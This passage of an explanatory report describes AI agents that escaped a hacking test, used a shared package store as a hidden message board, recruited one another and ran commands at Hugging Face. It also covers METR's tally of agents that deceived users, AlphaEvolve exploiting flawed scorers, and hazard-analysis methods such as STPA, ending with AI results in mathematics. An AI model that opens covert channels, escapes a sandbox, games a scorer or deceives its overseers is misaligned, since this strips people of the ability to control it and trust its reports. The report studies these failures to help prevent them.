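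However, the agents found those means differently. Layzell's circuit scored higher as soon as it picked up a signal. The agents got no reward for naming a folder after a question, and they worked on their shared projects for days without any reward, so they had to expect a benefit that no score had yet confirmed. The objection also applies only to the message board, since the agents needed previously unknown software flaws to get from the store to the internet and to run commands at Hugging Face.

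OpenAI's staff had already seen agents use the store this way on June 27, when they traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using it as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. The message board was therefore no longer an unforeseen means by July, though it is less clear whether a hazard review would have caught the attack that resulted from it.

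### Different models with the same tools

The break-in involved two models that took the same test and used the same store. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two as similar in scale but had trained the internal model to be especially persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

If OpenAI had launched both models in equal numbers, an agent running the internal model would have been about 19 times as likely to join the attack as one running Sol. The number of launches for each model is not public, so the true ratio could be much smaller. Sol could carry out important parts of the attack, and one of its agents reproduced the method for running commands on Hugging Face's workers. This suggests the models differed more in persistence and in how readily they joined other agents than in knowledge.

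ExploitGym's published results allow a cleaner comparison because the number of attempts is known. Each model had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit and the software's standard defenses switched off.

| Model | Program that ran it | Flags captured through the intended flaw | Flags captured another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 54 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 120 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 21 |
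| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 69 |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, intended solutions slightly more than doubled, while unintended ones rose eightfold. The agents had the same instructions and tools, so a wider action interface cannot explain the increase. The comparison between the Claude models is less exact because Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Wang and colleagues found that agents usually came across a more useful flaw near the one they were studying. Less often, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the program for a new one.

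More time did not let the weaker Claude model, Opus 4.6, catch up with Mythos Preview. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing new after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding solutions well after two hours. The benefit of extra search therefore depends on the model, at least over a few hours. Both are language-model agents, so systems of the same type can differ greatly in reach. Nobody has measured how much more GPT-5.5 knew than GPT-5.4, so we can't tell from these figures whether its reach grew out of proportion to its knowledge.

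### How common such episodes are

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, all collected before the break-in. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about what it was doing. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

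The list does not show how often agents behave this way. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only the 18 it found most interesting. Another 24 cases came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. Two came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

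METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to pass a test, although 66 of the 100 whose motives Wijk and colleagues examined showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure.

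## Listing hazards in advance when the means are unknown

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found one another through a package store that was not designed to keep its users apart. A review before the test might have caught that. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and chemical plants have long used set procedures to list what could go wrong before switching a system on. These procedures replace the open-ended question of what might happen with a finite list of smaller ones. To make the list finite, each procedure rests on assumptions about which behaviors are possible.

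### Three ways to list hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component of a system and the ways it could fail, then works out the cause of each failure, its effect on the whole system, how someone would notice it, and what would prevent or limit the damage. For a car's brakes, one entry might say that a worn hose could leak, the car would then take longer to stop, a warning light would come on, and mechanics should replace the hose every few years. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) classes FMEA as a bottom-up method, because the analyst reasons from components to the system.

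FMEA assumes that accidents begin when a part fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a counterexample from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Every part worked as designed, but the cars were disabled when the ferries moved, and tow trucks had to pull them ashore.

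A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with what the designers want the system to do. It comes from industries such as chemicals. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the standard for it, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which describes roughly these steps:

1. A team divides the system into parts and states the design intent of each part in terms of properties such as flow, temperature or data.
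2. The team applies a fixed list of guide words to each property. The basic ones are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. *Early*, *late*, *before* and *after* cover timing.
3. For every deviation that seems credible, the team discusses causes, consequences and safeguards, and records the result.

For a pipe that should carry water into a tank, *more* suggests an overflow, *reverse* suggests that the tank drains back into the supply, and *as well as* suggests contamination.

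HAZOP assumes that every hazard is a departure from a stated intent. According to the IEC, a study is comprehensive only if the properties cover all aspects of the intent and the guide words cover all possible deviations. The guide word *other than* nominally covers anything that could happen instead of the intent, but the team still has to think of what that might be.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the outcomes that people want to avoid. It has four steps:

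1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, then the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard. A faulty radio is only a possible cause, so it does not belong on this list.
2. The team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, the team asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
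4. The team writes scenarios that explain why each of these might happen.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows the kind of cause that the last step looks for. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, which made the sensors signal a touchdown. The software registered the craft as landed and shut down the engines while it was still 40 meters up. No component had broken. Engineers knew to expect the false signals, but the software's requirements had left them out.

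STPA depends on the control-structure diagram including the paths that matter. Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that these diagrams do not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are. A diagram of Layzell's oscillator experiment would therefore probably have left out the nearby computers whose radio signals the circuits picked up. Leveson and Thomas also report that in comparisons STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, including the causes of some accidents that the analysts had not been told about. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so comparisons by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

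### A shared package store under review

Suppose a company plans to run thousands of agents, each working alone on its own task, without direct internet access but able to fetch software from a shared package store. Anyone who reviews this design after July 2026 has the benefit of hindsight, so the exercise can show whether the hazard could be listed using these methods, but not whether a real team would have listed it.

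With FMEA, the analyst would probably write that the store could go down or deliver a damaged package, or that the barrier between the store and the internet could fail. The last entry covers the agents' later escape in general terms. The analyst would not list the message board, because the store was working normally when the agents posted their messages.

For HAZOP, suppose the team states the design intent as "deliver requested packages to agents". The guide words might then produce these entries:

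| Guide word | Deviation | What the team would probably write |
|---|---|---|
| No | The package does not arrive | The agent cannot finish its task |
| More | Agents request too many packages | The store slows down and delays other runs |
| Part of | The package is incomplete | The software misbehaves and spoils the result |
| As well as | Something extra arrives with the package | The package contains malicious code |
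| Reverse | Data travels from an agent to the store | An agent damages a package that others use |
| Other than | The store delivers the wrong thing | The agent installs software it should not have |
| After | Data stays in the store when a run ends | Old files fill the disk |

This table almost includes the message board, where one agent sends data to the store, the data stays there, and another agent reads it. But the team examines one combination of guide word and property at a time, so it might not connect the entries for *reverse* and *after*.

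The wording of the design intent matters more. If the team had written "deliver requested packages and keep the agents separate", the guide word *no* would immediately have given "the agents are not separate". The IEC says that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, so the shorter wording is more likely.

With STPA, the team has to name the losses first. These might be test results that do not show what an agent can do alone, and damage to other people's computers. Two hazards follow: agents in separate runs exchange information, and an agent acts on a computer outside the test. Neither mentions the store. In the control structure, staff start and stop runs, and the store accepts or refuses what agents send it. The third step might produce these entries:

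| How the action could be unsafe | The store accepts data from an agent | Staff stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | No hazard | A run continues although its agents are exchanging information |
| Done | Agents in other runs can read the data | Staff stop a harmless run and lose its results |
| Wrong time or order | The data arrives after the agent's run should have ended | Staff act only after an agent has reached an outside computer |
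| Wrong duration | The data stays there for later runs to read | Staff resume the run before anyone has repaired the cause |

The team then looks for reasons. The store might accept the data because its designers assumed agents would use it only for packages. Staff might let a run continue because they saw the messages but did not think they were important, which is close to what happened at OpenAI in June.

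STPA works best here because the team has to write down the unwanted state before it looks at any component. It would still not have revealed that agents would recruit one another or search Hugging Face for clues about a scorer. The second hazard covers the attack without those details. But a team that cannot see how a hazard could arise may give it a low priority, as PHP's developers did with a flaw that nobody knew how to exploit.

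### What published reviews found and missed

About a year before the break-in, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined a hypothetical AI company whose research agent might leak the company's code. The hazards include the agent creating unauthorized communication channels. In one scenario, the agent uses ordinary file storage to keep information that a memory reset should have erased. One cause Mylius gives is that the designers wrongly assumed the agent would use the files only for its task. OpenAI's designers made much the same mistake about the package store. In another scenario, staff delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish the research.

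This is good evidence that a methodical reviewer can come close to identifying such a hazard without hindsight. The match is only partial, because that scenario has an agent leaving information for its own later sessions rather than hundreds of agents in separate runs organizing a joint project. Mylius also took the hazards from a threat model that was assumed to exist already, so STPA helped trace the causes of the unauthorized channels but didn't identify the channels themselves.

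Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts that guide an analyst through each part of a control loop and suggest how an AI system could escape control there. The July agents raised two problems that the paper names as limitations. It does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, and it does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend.

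Adaptations of FMEA mention groups of agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds communication failures and "emergent collective behavior" to the usual list, and *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) adds conflicts between agents. In July, though, the hazard was that the agents communicated successfully and many cooperated. "Emergent collective behavior" covers this but is so general that an analyst would still have to work out what to look for.

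Language models can do some of this work. Mylius argues that a structured method makes this easier because it splits the analysis into small tasks that people can check. A model that knows enough to find an unexpected route should also be able to suggest it to a reviewer. But a tool that uses a model this way can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, among others, unrecorded model calls, rules that change between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

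### Channels that nobody meant for messages

The general hazard behind the message board has been in the computing literature for more than 50 years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how someone can run another person's program on confidential data and be sure that it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson sorts the leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places that one program can write to and another can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce anyway, such as a bill, whose amount could encode a little information. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, are not intended to carry information at all.

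The package store was a storage channel in this sense. Its designers could have foreseen this type of hazard, even if nobody had thought of the store's folder names. The July agents had to find the channel themselves, whereas an untrustworthy owner could have written the leak into one of Lampson's programs in advance.

Lampson says that stopping all leaks requires listing every channel and then blocking each one. The number of channels is surprisingly large but finite, and Lampson doubts there will ever be a rigorous way to identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. A rule that the program may not call any other program would make the list unnecessary. Lampson considers this rule quite impractical, and it would have been impractical for OpenAI's agents, which needed extra software for their tasks.

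### Why one prohibition leads to another

Yudkowsky argues that listing forbidden means will fail no matter how diligently people compile the list. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a large penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. When they prohibit every known drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they prohibit giving people drugs by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

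Suppose an agent rates a harmful plan at 10, a slightly different harmful plan at 9.9 and the behavior its programmers want at 6. A penalty of 100 on the first plan makes the agent choose the second. The agent will choose the desired behavior only once the programmers have penalized every harmful plan it rates above 6. Similar plans usually get similar ratings because they work for the same reasons, so the replacement is often close to the plan it replaces.

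Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The agent must search for plans that satisfy some criterion, the domain must be rich, and the people in charge must be unable to state exactly what they value. In idealized tic-tac-toe, banning the center square works because a person can check that no other square serves the same purpose. In chess, programmers do not need to ban bad positions one by one because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

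Similarly, before the break-in, the agents soon found another way to post messages after OpenAI restricted its package store. Arbital points out that people also find workarounds when a government bans a profitable practice, and often settle on the closest practice that is still legal.

Gaps in a list of hazards matter more when the system can find more of the routes to harm. Suppose 20 routes lead to the same harm, and reviewers have a 90 percent chance of blocking each one, independently. The chance that they block all 20 is about 12 percent. A blind search with a one in 1,000 chance of finding any given route would find an open one only 0.2 percent of the time. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finding each route would find an open one 64 percent of the time. The assumption of independence probably makes the 64 percent figure too high, because a model trained on human text will tend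 to find the same routes that human reviewers think of, and the reviewers will have blocked many of those.

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replies on the page that a system built to maximize one thing, with penalties to exclude bad solutions, would be hopeless for many reasons. He therefore expects sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky agrees to state on the page that the problem comes from maximizing over a rich domain in which nobody can specify values precisely.

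Language-model agents fit this description only partly, because they can respond to general categories as well as to specific bans. One of the July agents dropped a plan because another agent called it social engineering. But categories can leave gaps too. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, rejected price cartels but not invented quotes. Yudkowsky concludes that developers should approve a limited set of strategies instead of forbidding bad ones.

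### Means that nobody can imagine

All the plans in Yudkowsky's example are easy to understand once someone describes them. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, goes further and asks whether there are ideas necessary for understanding physical reality that human brains can never form. These ideas would be as fundamental as the idea of a question, which a paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot form.

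This is different from a fact that people cannot discover. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand what the number would mean. It also goes further than Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, because a person from the 11th century could have learned the missing physics.

If a machine could use ideas of this sort, no team could list the means those ideas made available. The July break-in did not involve such ideas, since the investigators could explain the agents' methods in ordinary language afterwards. Wolpert also suggests that human science may be limited because people express it entirely in finite strings of symbols. Language models learn from such strings and act by producing more of them, so they may share the limit. For now, the practical problem is the means that people would understand but did not think of.

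### Listing outcomes and limiting the interface

People can often describe a harm without knowing how it would come about. Leveson and Thomas recommend stating hazards without mentioning their causes, and usually listing no more than seven to ten. The single line "agents in separate runs exchange information" covers both the use of folder names and methods nobody has thought of. In the pricing experiments, a regulator could not have listed which prices to forbid but could have measured whether customers were paying well above the competitive level.

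Listing outcomes does not prevent them, and someone still has to be able to tell when one has occurred. The list can also be incomplete. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had guarded against harm to the operator but not to strangers.

A second reply is to reason from what the interface permits. Thompson could let evolution try any circuit because no configuration could damage the chip. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language-model agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has only three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues that the treatment is the reason.

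Doshi and colleagues use STPA to derive the requirement that notifications must not reveal private information without the user's permission. They turn this into an exact rule that no e-mail may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. They then describe the tools and rules in Alloy, a language for formal models, whose software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people.

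This kind of check covers every sequence in the model, so nobody has to foresee the agent's plan, but the model must be accurate. The rule in the example concerns only e-mail. If colleagues can read a meeting's description, the agent could reveal the appointment there, so the developers would also have to treat the calendar as a way to send information. The calendar would then be one of Lampson's storage channels.

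Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes it hard to write precise safety requirements for them. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent. An agent with a shell can write new programs, so a complete model of what it can do would have to cover everything those programs could do.

### Inability and safety cases

Developers can also argue that a system is unable to cause a certain harm even if the interface permits it. Mylius cites a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for making this argument about cyberattacks. The argument needs no list of routes to the harm if tests show that the agent cannot complete any of them. But it may hold only for the model the developers tested, with the tools and time they allowed. A later model may be able to do much more, as GPT-5.5 could on ExploitGym. Tests of single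 agents are also weak evidence of what hundreds of them can do together.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Several groups of researchers whom Mylius cites proposed safety cases for AI developers in 2024, and OpenAI adopted the method in 2026. Mylius shows how to build a safety case from an STPA. The main claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a given setting. It rests on claims that the developers will prevent each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, then about the actions that control them, the ways those actions could go wrong, and the causes. Evidence that a safeguard deals with each cause supports the whole argument.

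In an ordinary review, a project may go ahead if nobody thinks of a serious problem, but a safety case requires someone to show that agents in separate runs cannot exchange information. Nobody could have shown this for a store where users could see one another's activity, and a reviewer could have noticed the missing evidence without thinking of folder names.

The argument is still only as complete as its list of losses and hazards. Mylius holds that developers cannot have high assurance in a safety case unless they find those hazards systematically. Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the break-in, doubted in 2025 that AI companies would produce high-assurance safety cases, citing the difficulty of achieving enough security and handling models that might scheme against their developers. Mylius replies that even without such assurance, STPA would give companies a better basis for judging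 risks. It need not take much work either. In a pilot study of service reliability at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google estimated in its report that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

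## Mathematical discoveries: recombination or invention

Hazards would be easier to list in advance if language models could only recombine what people have already written, because a reviewer could then look up every part of an agent's plan. The agents' social tactics are consistent with this limit, since people were inventing rival quotes and forming cartels long before computers. Critics of language models often claim more generally that a system trained to predict human text can rearrange that text but cannot add to it.

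Mathematics is a good place to test this because a proof is either right or wrong, and specialists can search the earlier literature for its ingredients. Software can also check proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from the axioms.

The literature search matters because some apparently new solutions have already been published. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped get about 100 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked as solved after October 2025, mostly by finding existing literature. Retrieving a known result requires even less invention than recombining known ideas.

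### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds in *The Creative Mind* (1990), and each would leave different traces in a proof.

| Kind | Example | Evidence in a mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Combining familiar ideas | A poet compares two things that nobody had compared | The main ingredients appear in earlier papers, but never together |
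| Exploring a given space | A composer writes a new fugue within the usual rules of harmony | The proof takes a known method further than anyone had managed |
| Changing the space | Geometers drop one of Euclid's axioms | The proof needs a concept that earlier work lacked or ruled out, and mathematicians can then ask questions they could not have stated before |

AlphaGo's Move 37 was exploration, because the rules of Go stayed the same. The objection to language models is that they may combine ideas and explore a space of possibilities but never change that space.

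"New" is ambiguous too. An idea can be new to a system's designers, new to the field, or new in kind, meaning that it changes the space. Designers can report their own surprise, but showing that an idea is new to the field requires a literature search, and showing that it is new in kind requires specialists to explain why the earlier concepts were not enough.

### AlphaEvolve: a model proposes and a program scores

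Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, is a hybrid of a language model and a narrow optimizer. Users give it a starting program and a program that scores results. AlphaEvolve picks some of its best programs so far, prompts a language model to improve them, runs the new versions and keeps those that score well. Thompson's evolved circuits came from the same kind of loop, but his algorithm flipped bits at random, while AlphaEvolve's changes come from a model trained on a great deal of code.

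One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller matrices and using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. The evolutionary loop and the larger language model both contributed, since DeepMind's researchers got worse results when they removed the loop or used only a smaller model.

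Later that year a group including the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It often did best by writing programs that themselves searched for a good answer, so the language model was designing narrow optimizers. It also exploited flaws in the scoring programs, much as evolved controllers had exploited flaws in simulators.

All this is exploration. The people who write the scoring program decide what counts as progress. AlphaEvolve needs candidates that a program can score, and a theorem about every possible flow of a fluid does not provide them.

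### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in finite time. Under the official problem statement, a blowup driven by a smooth outside force also counts.

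On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found such a blowup. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, and Lean verified the result. The search took 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time if all the agents ran throughout.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to construct blowups with an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, describes it using an abstract equation N(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* is the force. The construction proceeds in stages:

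1. Start with a flow that varies slowly from place to place and solves N(*u*_lo) = *f*_lo.
2. Add a correction, *u*_hi, that varies much faster. Choose it so that N(*u*_lo + *u*_hi) is almost equal to N(*u*_lo). A small extra force, *f*_hi, makes up the difference.
3. Treat the sum as the new starting flow and repeat with a still faster correction.

The corrections must be large enough to make the flow blow up, while the extra forces must be small enough to add up to a smooth force. Tao (2026) explains in a shorter post that the slow part of the flow exponentially amplifies the fast part, which barely affects the slow part.

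The hard requirement is that the force be smooth. Suppose the correction at stage *k* oscillates about 10^*k* times per meter and needs an extra force of size 10^(−2*k*). The extra forces are 0.01, 0.0001 and so on, which have a finite sum. But each derivative multiplies the stage-*k* piece by about 10^*k*. The second derivatives therefore all have size about 1, and their sum need not be finite, so the force may not be smooth. If the extra forces shrink like 10^(−*k*²) instead, the sum is finite for every derivative and the force is smooth.

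Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier blowups needed forces that were not fully smooth. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster removed this limitation for three simpler sets of fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They had a great deal of help from language models. Tao thought their variant was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes as well. Alpöge and Buckmaster published just before OpenAI's announcement, earlier than they had planned.

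### The dispute over the method

Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was approaching the prize problem through a smooth force, and that a model would not choose that approach within days of receiving the problem statement. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI staff first said there had been very little human input. It then emerged that a whole team had been involved, and that it had started with the version without a force and had also set the model to work on easier equations. Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not accuse the company of using private data.

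OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

An agent could have chosen a smooth force without a tip, because the official problem statement lists that option. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the direction and the agents followed it to the end. If OpenAI is right, the agents still had Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work to draw on. Neither account gives much reason to think that the agents changed the space, though they did go further along a hard route than any person had.

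The smaller dispute over who contributed what may be impossible to settle. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a list of unsolved problems for testing AI, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. Epoch AI withheld that label in one case because an author said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning.

### The same equations without a force

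On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a fluid can blow up with no external force acting on it. The work again relied heavily on AI and included a version that Lean can check. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the proof follows "one of the expected paths", which has two parts.

The first is to compute a flow that is approximately self-similar in discrete steps, meaning it keeps turning into a smaller and faster copy of itself. If a flow solves the Navier–Stokes equations, so does a copy at half the size and twice the speed, and everything in the copy takes a quarter of the time. Suppose the flow turns into such a copy after one second. The copy then takes a quarter of a second to do the same, the next copy takes a sixteenth, and so on. The flow therefore goes through infinitely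 many copies in 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or four thirds of a second, and because its speed doubles with each copy, the speed grows without bound in that time.

A computer can find such a flow only approximately, so the second part is to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. The square root of 2 is a much simpler example. Nobody can write out all its digits, but it must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, because the square of 1.414 is a little less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is a little more.

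Tao had already written in September that mathematicians widely expected a blowup without a force to be possible, so they had foreseen both the answer and the route. They lacked the approximate flow and estimates sharp enough to prove that an exact flow was nearby. Supplying those is exploration in Boden's sense, however difficult it was.

### Polytopes too large to build

A polytope is a shape with flat sides, like a cube, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, as it is for the cube.

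The question matters for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. The limits define a polytope. The classic simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one, so the method cannot be fast if every route there is long.

Francisco Santos answered Hirsch's question in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter slightly exceeded the proposed bound. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then moved to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which holds that some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions, perhaps a very large one, bounds the diameter of every polytope. Some researchers believed this, some did not, and most were unsure.

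In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading Polymath3, an open online collaboration that set out in 2010 to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Five years later, he chose the sunflower conjecture, a statement about families of sets, for a second collaboration. A large group of capable people had therefore tried and failed to solve both problems before November 24, 2026, when OpenAI released a disproof of the first conjecture and a proof of the second.

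OpenAI's model found polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any fixed power of the number of sides. Huiberts calls the result "remarkably strong" because the diameters still grow this fast when a step can cross a low-dimensional face instead of following an edge.

Random trial is an unlikely explanation for this result. Santos needed only one polytope, but no single polytope can refute the polynomial version, since a large enough polynomial will accommodate any one example. Huiberts also gives a figure, obtained from an AI tool, of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest polytope in the new construction. Writing that number out would take about ten billion billion digits. No program could have built such an object and measured its diameter, so the disproof needed a general argument.

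The answer was certainly new to the field, but it is harder to establish whether the argument is new in kind. Huiberts had not read the proof and believed it because of the Lean certificate, and Kalai reports that Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the November results. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt, the computing time or how much its researchers guided the work.

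### How many problems, and what sort

Three examples could be lucky finds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. However, mentions measure a problem's fame, not its depth. Famous problems have also usually attracted many partial results, which give a system that combines known ideas more to work with.

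Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI therefore does not seem to find mainly counterexamples, although proposing and scoring works well for them. The three results above are not typical, because each refutes a general claim by constructing something.

OpenAI's October 6 release contains the same proportion of counterexamples, 78 among the 372 problems it covers, or 21 percent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made headway on roughly one in eleven. The average result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. That is far less than 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, so large-scale search cannot explain most of these results.

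### Old tools in unexpected places

The best case for calling the October results recombination is a proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2. Before October, nobody had proved that their real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's model proved that none exceeds 7/8. The proof contains a new sieve, a tool for sorting numbers by their factors, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

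Yet specialists did not expect it. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving so strong an intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Results are not predictable just because they recombine known tools. A field with 1,000 known tools has 499,500 pairs of tools and about 166 million sets of three, so someone can know every tool and still have no idea which set will work. A reviewer who tries to list an agent's plans by looking up their parts has the same problem.

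In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognizes a favorite trick in solutions by OpenAI's model. The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. The model used it, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative", and also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

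Some of the methods were new to people working in the field. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later human researchers adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture. They would presumably have done this earlier if they had known the technique could do it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 October results and expects mathematicians to use them for much else once they understand them.

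One October result comes closer to changing the space. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open. A certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions would have extended the old answer to fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof avoids defining the whole numbers. Dropping a requirement that has held people up looks a little like dropping one of Euclid's axioms. However, logicians had already discussed weaker substitutes for the formula, and the proof doesn't change the question itself.

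The Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be the most revealing case. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of a generalized form of it, which an internal Anthropic model had produced entirely in Lean. Tao says a very early analysis suggests the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. Those are existing tools, but the proof is enormous and mathematicians are still extracting its strategy, so it could also contain a concept that nobody has recognized yet.

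### Whether human inventions would pass

Few human inventions have no ingredients in earlier work, so a test that requires this cannot show what language models lack compared with humans. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently developed non-Euclidean geometry around 1830 by dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Girolamo Saccheri had already worked out many consequences of denying that axiom in 1733, hoping to reach a contradiction. Évariste Galois changed algebra by studying groups of permutations instead of looking for formulas that solve equations, but Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied permutations of an equation's solutions some sixty years earlier.

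Boden's third kind of creativity is a fairer standard, and the human cases meet it better than the 2026 results do. Bolyai and Lobachevsky treated Saccheri's supposed absurdities as a geometry in its own right, and mathematicians could then ask what other geometries there were. None of the 2026 results has yet had a similar effect, but most are only weeks or months old, and mathematicians took decades to recognize the value of Galois's work.

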